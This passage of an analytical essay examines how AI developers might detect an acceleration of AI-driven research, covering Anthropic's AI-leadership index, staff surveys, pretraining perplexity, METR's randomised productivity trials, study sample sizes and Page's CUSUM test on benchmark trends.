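A developer can also ask how much of its research AI leads. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers a way to measure this, modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists while a person leads and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

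Anthropic uses the same scale, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5. According to a Chinese technology site's report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company built its index in four steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
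3. Claude, Anthropic's own model, investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the level.

In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic published these figures on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, when the August reading was only two to seven weeks old. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly.

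Anthropic must have calculated the February figure later, because Epoch AI didn't publish its scale until June and Anthropic drew its task list from July records. The company therefore couldn't have watched this index rise that spring, though it may have been tracking other indicators.

The rise may also exaggerate how much the work has changed. Nearly all of the work is at least at AL3, so a large part of it is one step below the level that counts as "leads". If a slightly better model raises many tasks to that level at once, the index can jump from 1 to 26 percent while researchers save only a little more time.

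The 26 percent figure also doesn't translate directly into speed. If all tasks used to take equal time and the ones Claude leads now take people no time, people still have to do the other 74 percent. The uplift is then 1/0.74, or 1.35x, and Greenblatt's rule gives a multiplier of about 1.2x. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2x, so most of the speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead with AI's help, or from something other than labour.

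Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem of a model rating its own work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude consistently overrates AI's contribution, the reported level is too high, but a sharp rise is probably still real. Switching to a newer Claude as the judge is worse, because it might grade the same work differently and create a false trend. Anthropic, or the outside evaluators it plans to bring in, could test for this by having the new judge rate old records and having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers.

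### Asking the staff

Surveys are the cheapest way to cover the parts of research that leave few records. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, and how much they expect AI tools to speed up progress over the next six months. These forecasts could give advance warning if they prove reasonably accurate.

People's own reports of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. They may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they take it for granted. They may also stop mentioning a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as their job. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

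Even an honest answer is hard to convert into a speed multiplier, because estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in March 2026. That exceeds the 3.5x required under Greenblatt's rule, but Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the requirement is about 5x. Anthropic's own estimate, which Redwood disputes, was roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x.

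The wording of survey questions matters too. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers "fraction of work done by AIs" a nearly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a researcher all day, she may report an enormous speed-up, even though she would never have made the chart without AI. A better question is how much faster she would have to work without AI to be equally useful. A developer that asks the same people this every month could at least see whether their answers are rising.

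### Pretraining loss

A developer can look for faster progress in an unfinished model. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability. Staff score the model on unfamiliar text by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the model's cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss.

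Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one point and 0.25 at the next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, predicting the text is as hard for the model as choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers on November 22, 2026, as The Vanguard USA reported in *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). His OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, charts the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its internal codebase. The log-perplexities below come from the post, and the other columns are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

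| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Staff can measure the loss on every copy of the model that they save during training, using only text that the model hasn't seen. They don't have to teach it to follow instructions, give it tools or write an exam for it. The loss falls throughout training, so they should compare each copy with earlier models at the same stage. If a run is well ahead of its predecessor halfway through, that is evidence of better methods, more computing power or better data, weeks before anyone can use the model.

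The chart also shows that perplexity would have missed the 2024 acceleration that came with reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart, on either side of that acceleration, but their perplexity differed little, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI points out that reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity.

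In 2026 the loss fell steeply. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though it reports that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Nobody could have worked out that breakdown from the loss alone. A developer can at least separate out the effect of computing power, because it knows how much each run used. Suppose a run uses three times as much computing power as last year's run and reaches a loss that would have needed nine times as much with last year's methods. Better methods and data account for the remaining factor of three, and that efficiency gain is a better indicator than the raw loss.

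Outsiders usually have to infer efficiency from benchmark scores, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Estimates range from about 3x a year to the 60x suggested in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which concerns the compute needed to match what earlier models could do. One commenter there notes that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, which inflates the high estimates, and that estimates from pretraining leave out everything that happens afterwards. A developer should keep using one method, because switching could look like a twentyfold acceleration.

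Perplexity can mislead in similar ways. A model that cuts text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can be higher even if the model is no worse. OpenAI changed how it cuts text with GPT-4o, and thezvi warns that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte when companies cut text differently. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, and this score is directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and cut it the same way.

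Some of any text is unpredictable, so a language model's loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.6, a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while an equal drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. A steady fall in loss could therefore hide accelerating progress, and an analyst who waited for the line to steepen might notice the acceleration too late.

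Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. He didn't name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Differences between companies' data are a serious problem for a shared limit, but they matter much less when a developer compares its own runs on a fixed text.

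### Benchmark scores of internal models

Benchmark scores come later but are closer to what people mean by AI progress, and they include gains made after pretraining. Anthropic gave METR data over about 11 weeks, and ETV Bharat reports that it included scores of unreleased models. Analysts can use such scores without waiting for a release, but they still have to interpret them.

One high score can still mislead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump on the company's own index may be partly due to its size, since it seems to belong to a new, larger class of models. If so, the pace of improvement could drop back after this increase in size. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to outside ones.

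### Pairing a fast indicator with a slow one

Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together so that one makes up for another's weaknesses, which works only if the weaknesses differ. Agent spending, merged code and staff surveys can all rise because people are excited about a new coding tool, so all three together may be little better evidence than one. Pretraining loss doesn't share this weakness, because it doesn't depend on how excited people are.

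A reasonable rule is to begin low-effort, reversible preparations when a fast indicator crosses its threshold, and to use a slower indicator with different weaknesses to decide whether to take more demanding measures. The developer should choose both indicators in advance and set a date for the slower reading. If no reading arrives by then, it should act as if the fast indicator were right, so that a delay doesn't become a reason to do nothing.

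In an example with invented numbers, managers think there is a 20 percent chance that research has doubled in pace. The code count would pass its threshold in 90 percent of real doublings, but also in 30 percent of cases without one. If it passes, the chance of a doubling rises to 43 percent, which is enough to justify preparing but probably not stopping a training run. The loss, adjusted for computing power, would beat expectations in 80 percent of real doublings and in 5 percent of other cases. The chance would then rise from 43 percent to 92 percent if the loss beats expectations, or fall to 14 percent if it doesn't.

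If a slower indicator shows no change after an early warning, a developer should dismiss the warning only if the slower indicator could have detected that kind of speed-up. In 2024, OpenAI's pretraining loss would have been a bad reason to dismiss a warning, because the gains were coming from reasoning. A developer that suspects such gains should test saved copies of its models on benchmarks instead.

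In the eleven-month example, the code count might cross its threshold after one month, while the loss from a finished training run, which is clearer evidence, would be available after about five. If protective measures take four months to prepare, a developer that starts when the code count crosses its threshold has them ready in month five. A developer that waits for the loss has them ready in month nine, and one that waits for three models and a management review has them ready in month fifteen.

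## How long a controlled study takes

A randomised controlled study can show how fast the same people would have worked without AI, at least for the tasks it covers, which code counts and staff surveys can't do. Participants list the tasks they plan to do, and the researchers toss a coin for each task to decide whether AI is allowed. They then compare how long the two groups of tasks took. Because only chance decides which tasks are done with AI allowed, a large enough difference in time must come from AI.

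Participants have to describe each task before the coin toss. Otherwise they could pick tasks to suit the result, or split one job into three and appear to have done more.

### METR's first study

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this kind at METR with programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled in a form, about 20 qualified and were available, and 16 supplied the final data. Each received basic training in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, during a 30-minute call and sent in a list of real tasks from their own project.

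The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. That comes to about $74,000 for the working time alone, so money is not the main obstacle to such a study.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when programmers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. This estimate adjusts for task difficulty, using forecasts the programmers made before the coin toss. A simple comparison of averages gives a larger slowdown, 34 percent, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

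The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Some of the programmers said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. The programmers also knew their projects very well, after an average of five years working on them, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings, so they did have some idea of where it would help most.

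This gap is a poor basis for correcting other surveys, for instance by dividing every self-reported gain by 1.5, because the study covered 16 people doing one kind of work with tools that are now old. The study does show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, even after weeks of using it. METR (2026) cited such findings when it concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk.

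People's estimates have since risen. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down many of the study's programmers. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the study.

Most of the tasks took place in February and March 2025, and the paper came out in July, about four months later. Some exit interviews happened up to six weeks after a programmer's last task. People also labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. That work helped explain the slowdown, but a developer that only wanted to know whether its researchers had suddenly become faster could skip it.

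### The programmers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The returning programmers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, a speed-up of 1.22x, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less time, a speed-up of 1.04x, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect.

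METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A programmer has eight ordinary tasks that take two hours each, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on them. She also has two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. All ten tasks would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 with it, a speed-up of 3x. If she submits only the eight ordinary ones, the study finds 1.1x. (The 3x would itself be too high if she would never have spent 20 hours on those two tasks.)

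METR noticed several other problems:

- It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.
- Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

The refusals are an especially serious problem if the study is meant to warn of a speed-up. As AI gets better, more people refuse to work without it, and participants withhold more of the tasks where it helps most, so the study underestimates the speed-up most when the speed-up is large. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

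Both studies also reported on tools that were no longer the newest.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | Mostly February and March 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Result published | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Size | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | 57 programmers, over 800 tasks |
| AI tested | Mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex; METR doesn't name the models |
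| Current when the result appeared | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%). New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

A company has more control over its own staff than METR has over outside participants. It can make participation part of their job for a week and draw tasks from its project tracker, so that they can't withhold any tasks. METR is considering a similar approach for outsiders, with shorter, more intense experiments and perhaps higher pay.

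Another solution is to give everyone the same task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 software engineers at Google and found that AI cut the time by about 21 percent, though with a wide confidence interval. They tested tools from the summer of 2024 and published in October, so this design can also be quicker. However, the result may depend heavily on which task the researchers choose.

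### How many tasks a study needs

The number of tasks a study needs depends on how much task times vary and how large the speed-up is. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time, because a speed-up shortens tasks by a proportion rather than by a fixed number of minutes. For example, if the standard deviation of log task time is 1 and the typical task takes an hour, about two thirds of tasks take between 22 minutes and 2.7 hours.

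The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real speed-up (80 percent power). They also accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when AI makes no difference. The number of tasks they need in each arm, with AI and without, is approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (ln speed-up)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. A 1.2x speed-up has a natural logarithm of 0.182, so detecting it requires about 472 tasks per arm. A 2x speed-up has a natural logarithm of 0.693 and requires about 33.

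The table assumes that participants together finish 40 tasks a week. METR's second study averaged around 30, and a large AI company could probably manage more than 40. The last two columns use a standard deviation of 0.6, which is roughly what the confidence interval in METR's first study implies after the adjustment for difficulty.

| True speed-up on tasks | Tasks per arm, SD 1 | Weeks | Tasks per arm, SD 0.6 | Weeks |
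|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,728 | 86 | 622 | 31 |
| 1.2x | 472 | 24 | 170 | 8.5 |
| 1.5x | 95 | 4.8 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 2x | 33 | 1.6 | 12 | 0.6 |

Asking participants to forecast how long each task will take is probably the easiest way to speed up a study. Forecasting takes them a few minutes and cuts the number of tasks the study needs by almost two thirds.

Detecting a large jump also takes little extra staff time. If the tasks take two hours without AI and one hour with it, then doing 33 of them without AI adds 33 hours, less than one person's working week.

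A study just large enough to detect a doubling is too small to measure it well. With 33 tasks per arm, a standard deviation of 1 and a best estimate of 2x, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2x to 3.2x. Narrowing that to within about 20 percent either way would take 231 tasks per arm, or nearly 12 weeks. A developer could reasonably start preparing once the study detects a doubling, and keep it running to get the more precise estimate.

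### What a standing study saves

If collecting the data to detect a 2x speed-up takes less than two weeks, most of the delay must come from the work before and after data collection. METR doesn't report in its papers how long design and recruitment took, so the set-up time below is an assumption. The 12 weeks for analysis, review and publication is slightly shorter than the corresponding period in METR's first study.

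| Stage | New study, 1.2x speed-up | New study, 2x speed-up | Standing study, 2x speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, recruitment and training | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 0 |
| Task collection | 24 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Analysis | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Review and publication | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week, internal only |
| Total | 44 weeks | 22 weeks | 4 weeks |

In the new study of a 2x speed-up, participants spend only two of the 22 weeks doing tasks, so doubling the number of participants would save just one week. A standing study saves 18 weeks because the company has already trained the participants, written the analysis code and decided who reads the result. When staff get a new internal model, the coin tosses continue. For a 1.2x speed-up, a standing study would still take about 26 weeks because participants would still have to complete enough tasks.

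A standing study also provides a baseline. Most AI companies already get some speed-up from AI, so they need to know whether it has grown, say from 1.5x to 3x. A company with no past data would have to measure the speed-up twice, before and after the change, with about 65 tasks per arm each time. By the time it suspected a jump, it would be too late for the first measurement. A company with a year of past data needs only about 33 new tasks per arm.

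But the baseline can drift, because people who always use AI may get worse at working without it, as Becker and colleagues point out. The measured speed-up would then grow even if AI stayed the same. To avoid this, the company can compare the newest model with the previous one instead of with no AI. Fewer people would refuse, because everyone keeps a good tool. The gains from successive models multiply, so if each of three models made staff 1.3 times as fast as the one before, staff would be about 2.2 times as fast overall. Errors also accumulate across comparisons, so the company should still occasionally run a test without AI.

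A study without a comparison group is even faster, but much less informative. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which twelve researchers worked on tasks with AI in a 100-minute session. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure or unclear roles.

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a randomised trial of its own researchers in 2026. The closest thing is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and led to a published report a week later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So outsiders can publish quickly when a company gives them access. But METR relied on existing records, interviews and informal Slack polls, and did not assign tasks at random. It considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put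 little effort into their answers. A four-week trial would have fitted easily into those 11 weeks if Anthropic had already had one ready.

### What short tasks leave out

Even a perfect task study measures uplift only on the tasks it includes, and that uplift can be much larger than the gain in the whole organisation's speed. METR asked its programmers to break their work into pieces of two hours or less where possible. Deciding which project to pursue, or noticing after two months that an approach won't work, doesn't fit into two hours. AI might help with such decisions much more or much less than it helps with code.

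METR also counted only the time that programmers actively spent on a task, so a three-day wait for a colleague to review the code counted as zero. That makes sense for measuring one person's effort, but such delays can cancel out the gains from faster coding. A Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, found that AI increased the amount of code developers produced by 30 percent, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5, which a METR-style study would have missed even as it recorded the faster coding.

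Researchers at MIT and Wharton found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741 percent but software releases by only 20 percent. Neither paper is about AI research, where long delays more often come from waiting for experiments to finish.

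A company could try to capture all this by randomising whole projects. To detect a doubling with the earlier assumptions, it would need 66 comparable projects, half of them without AI. If a project takes six months without AI, the study would take at least six months. By then, a company working at twice its previous speed would have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and it would probably have replaced the model it was testing. It would also have slowed 33 of its own projects, which few companies would accept while competing with other developers.

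Even that trial could overstate how much AI helps, because projects share the same chips. When only half the teams have AI, those teams can run more experiments by taking computing time that the others would have used. Once every team has AI, they all compete for that time. To find out how much faster the whole company has become, analysts have to look at the models it produces.

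## Telling a real change of pace from noise in a trend

Benchmark scores can show that a whole company has sped up, but only once the trend in its models' scores has clearly become steeper. That takes time because the gap between the new trend and the old one starts at zero. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles today. A model released in a month will be, on average, only about 1.25 points above the old trend. The gap will be 7.5 points after six months and 15 after a year.

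Individual models also score a few points above or below the trend. One might score high because it was trained with more compute than usual, and another might score low because it formats its answers badly. For the first few months after a change of pace, this noise is larger than the gap analysts are looking for.

### How many models it takes

In an illustrative example, the index rises 15 points a year and a new model arrives every two months, so each model normally scores 2.5 points higher than the last. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 points per model. For now, assume the analysts know the old trend exactly and the date when the pace may have changed.

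If the pace doubles, the next three models score on average 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old trend. Later models show more of the change, so the analysts give them more weight, in proportion to the expected gap. The average result, in standard errors, is:

(g / σ) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

Here g is the extra gain per model, σ is the noise and n is the number of models since the change. After three models at a doubled pace, this gives 2.5/3 × √14, or about 3.1 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a result of three or more standard errors only about once in 740 attempts.

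| New pace | Extra points per model | Models needed for about three standard errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.75 | 7 | 14 months |
| 1.5x | 1.25 | 5 | 10 months |
| 2x | 2.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| 3x | 5 | 2 | 4 months |

These times assume average luck. If the pace really has doubled, there is a 45 percent chance that the result after three models will be below three standard errors. After four models, the chance drops to about 6 percent.

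### Page's running total

The calculation above treats the question as something analysts ask once. A developer has to ask it again with every new model, and each time is another chance of a false alarm. Factories had this problem long before AI companies did. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), for inspectors who sample the output of a production line and want to know quickly when its quality changes. Statisticians call his test the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. The analyst keeps a running total S and updates it with each observation:

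Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

For an AI developer, xₙ is how far model n scored above the old trend, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The analyst subtracts a fixed allowance k, often 0.5, from each xₙ and adds the result to a running total. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold h.

As long as the pace hasn't changed, the subtraction keeps the total close to zero. The total can't go below zero, so a run of disappointing models doesn't create a deficit that a later speed-up would have to offset first. The analyst doesn't have to guess when the change happened, because the total can start climbing at any time.

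The table shows the test on invented scores, with h = 3. The pace doubles just after model 3.

| Model | Points above the old trend | In standard deviations | After subtracting 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.67 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 2 | +4 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 4 | +6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 5 | +3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| 6 | +10 | 3.33 | 2.83 | 5.50 |

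The alarm sounds at model 6, six months after the change. Model 5's score was disappointing, and an analyst who looked only at that score when it came out might have concluded that model 4 was a fluke.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) derives the best possible tradeoff. When false alarms are rare, with an average of γ observations between them, no test can get its worst-case average delay much below ln γ / I, where I is the average information one observation gives about the change. Page's test comes close to this limit.

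If noise is normally distributed and a change raises every score by d standard deviations, I is d²/2. For a rise of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 models, to the delay. That is about nine months if a new model arrives every two months. For a rise of two standard deviations, the same reduction in false alarms adds only 1.2 models.

A faster pace of progress is easier to detect than a constant shift because the gap from the old trend keeps growing. The next table shows the results of Page's test on the illustrative index. The false alarm intervals come from a standard approximation, and the delays are calculated assuming that the test's running total starts at zero and that the models after the change land exactly on the new trend.

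| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Delay at 2x | Delay at 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 years | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 20 years | 6 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 56 years | 8 months | 16 months |

Going from a false alarm every 6.5 years to one every 56 years takes only one extra model, so a developer that worries mainly about large jumps can use a fairly strict threshold. How strict it should be depends on the consequences of a false alarm for the developer. However, nobody can check these intervals against experience, because frontier language models have existed for only a few years. The intervals are accurate only if the noise meets the formula's assumptions.

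### What makes it slower

Analysts don't know the old trend exactly, and they usually don't know when the pace may have changed. The first calculation assumed they knew both, and the table shows how its result changes as these assumptions fail. As before, each delay is the time to reach about three standard errors, or 3.7 where the date is unknown.

| What the analysts have to work with | Delay at 2x | Delay at 1.3x |
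|---|---|---|
| Known trend, known date, independent errors | 6 months | 14 months |
| The change could have come at any of 12 dates | 8 months | 18 months |
| Each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before | 8 months | 20 months |
| Old trend estimated from four years of models | 8 months | 22 months |
| Old trend estimated from two years of models | 10 months | 42 months |
| Two years of models and 12 possible dates | 12 months | 70 months |

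An analyst who tests 12 possible dates for a change of pace and keeps the most striking one has 12 chances to mistake noise for a real change. Raising the threshold from 3 to about 3.7 standard errors is enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at the level of testing a single date.

Errors are likely to be correlated across successive models because these often share training data or an underlying pretrained model. If one model does unexpectedly well, the next probably will too, so two good scores in a row are weaker evidence of a change of pace than two independent scores would be.

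Uncertainty about the old trend is the biggest obstacle to detecting a change, especially a small one. With two years of models, the estimate of the old pace has a standard error of about 1.5 points a year. A 1.3x speed-up is a change of 4.5 points a year, only three times the standard error. An error in the old slope also produces a gap that grows month by month, just as a real speed-up would. Adding models from after the change helps only slowly, because analysts can't collect more models from before it.

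A longer history would make it easier to tell a real change from noise, but only if progress was steady throughout. Epoch AI's index has been rising faster since April 2024, so anyone looking for a further speed-up in October 2025 had only 18 months of data at the current pace to compare against.

A developer that looks only at a trend line might notice within about a year that the pace of progress has doubled, but it is unlikely to notice a 1.3x speed-up in time to act on it.

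### What makes it faster

Reducing noise shortens the delay more than adding models does. If the noise in the original example fell from 3 points to 1.5, the delay would drop from 6 months to 4 for a doubled pace and from 14 months to 10 for a pace 1.3 times the original. If the noise stayed the same but a model arrived every month, the delays would be 5 and 12 months. A developer can reduce noise by running each benchmark several times, adding benchmarks, and adjusting each score for the compute that went into the model.

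A developer first has to know how noisy its scores are, and the 3-point noise figure is only an assumption. Epoch AI has moved its index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

A developer can detect a change in the trend sooner than outsiders can, because its internal models give it more data points, and earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group tracks public models, warns that METR measures some models well after their release and skips others.

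Checkpoints, the copies of a model that staff save during training, can add a more recent point to the trend before a run ends. A checkpoint from halfway through a two-month run, for example, provides that point a month early. But ten checkpoints from one run provide far less evidence about the trend than ten separate models, because they share the same data, design and luck.

### Two speed-ups that took about two years to confirm

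The public record has two clear changes in the pace of progress, and both took much longer to establish than the ideal calculation suggests.

Epoch AI estimates that its index sped up in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. Its data ran to December 2025, so the evidence for this change took at most 20 months to build up. About 10 months would have been enough if the noise and model spacing matched the illustrative example, and if the old trend and the date of the change were already known. Over the 20 months, the field made as much progress as it would have made in about 38 months at the old pace.

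The other case is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR left out its shortest tasks, growth in 2023–2025 matched the longer trend to within 11 percent, which looks like no change. METR also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a later post on the data, points out that only six models supported this.

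| Reading | Evidence for a speed-up | Time since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, METR's paper | A possible doubling time of 3 to 5 months since 2024, from six models | 14 months |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | About 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against 210 historically | 20 months |
| January 2026, METR's update | About 3.5 months for models released since 2024 | 25 months |

In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, compared with only about 14 percent faster in 2024. Five months later, with new models and a revised test, the pace for the whole period looked about twice as fast as the old trend.

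The revised test may account for some of that difference, since the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the noise considerably. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound on the horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

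*METR Time Horizons* uses Epoch AI's index as a check and finds that it also sped up roughly twofold in early 2024. This agreement matters because steady progress can look like acceleration if points near the top of an index are easier to earn than points near the bottom. Two scales built in different ways are less likely to show this false acceleration at the same time, though both could overstate progress on the kinds of work that companies train their models to do best.

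Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes models' horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain, equal to roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace, had already happened by the time METR's update supported the faster trend.

Even then, readers disagreed about what kind of change it was. One commenter on the post looked at 80 percent horizons, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. He thought the line was flat after GPT-4, then steep while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then, after OpenAI's o3 model, no steeper than it had been originally. That would mean progress made one large jump and then returned to its normal pace. Another commenter wanted to see more models before calling the slowdown a trend, because it didn't appear in the 50 percent horizons.

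It is even harder to tell whether the pace keeps rising. METR (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how much faster than exponential the growth will be, and that there is little data on this. In the earlier comparison, a multiplier that doubled every six months produced only two more months of progress after a year than a constant 2x multiplier. On an index that rises 15 points a year, that difference is 2.5 points, which is less than the typical error for a single model.

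### One model far above the trend

In spring 2026, some people thought a new acceleration had begun. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

On Anthropic's own index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Epoch AI hadn't published a score for Mythos, but outside estimates suggested it was on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader objected that the outside estimates were only Anthropic's numbers converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, Todd had one piece of evidence rather than two that disagreed.

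One such model is weak evidence that progress has sped up. On the illustrative index, six months of progress in two months is a gain of 7.5 points, where analysts expected 2.5. That puts the model 5 points, or 1.7 standard deviations, above the trend. About one model in 20 would score that high by chance, so with six models a year, at least one would do so in about a quarter of years.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

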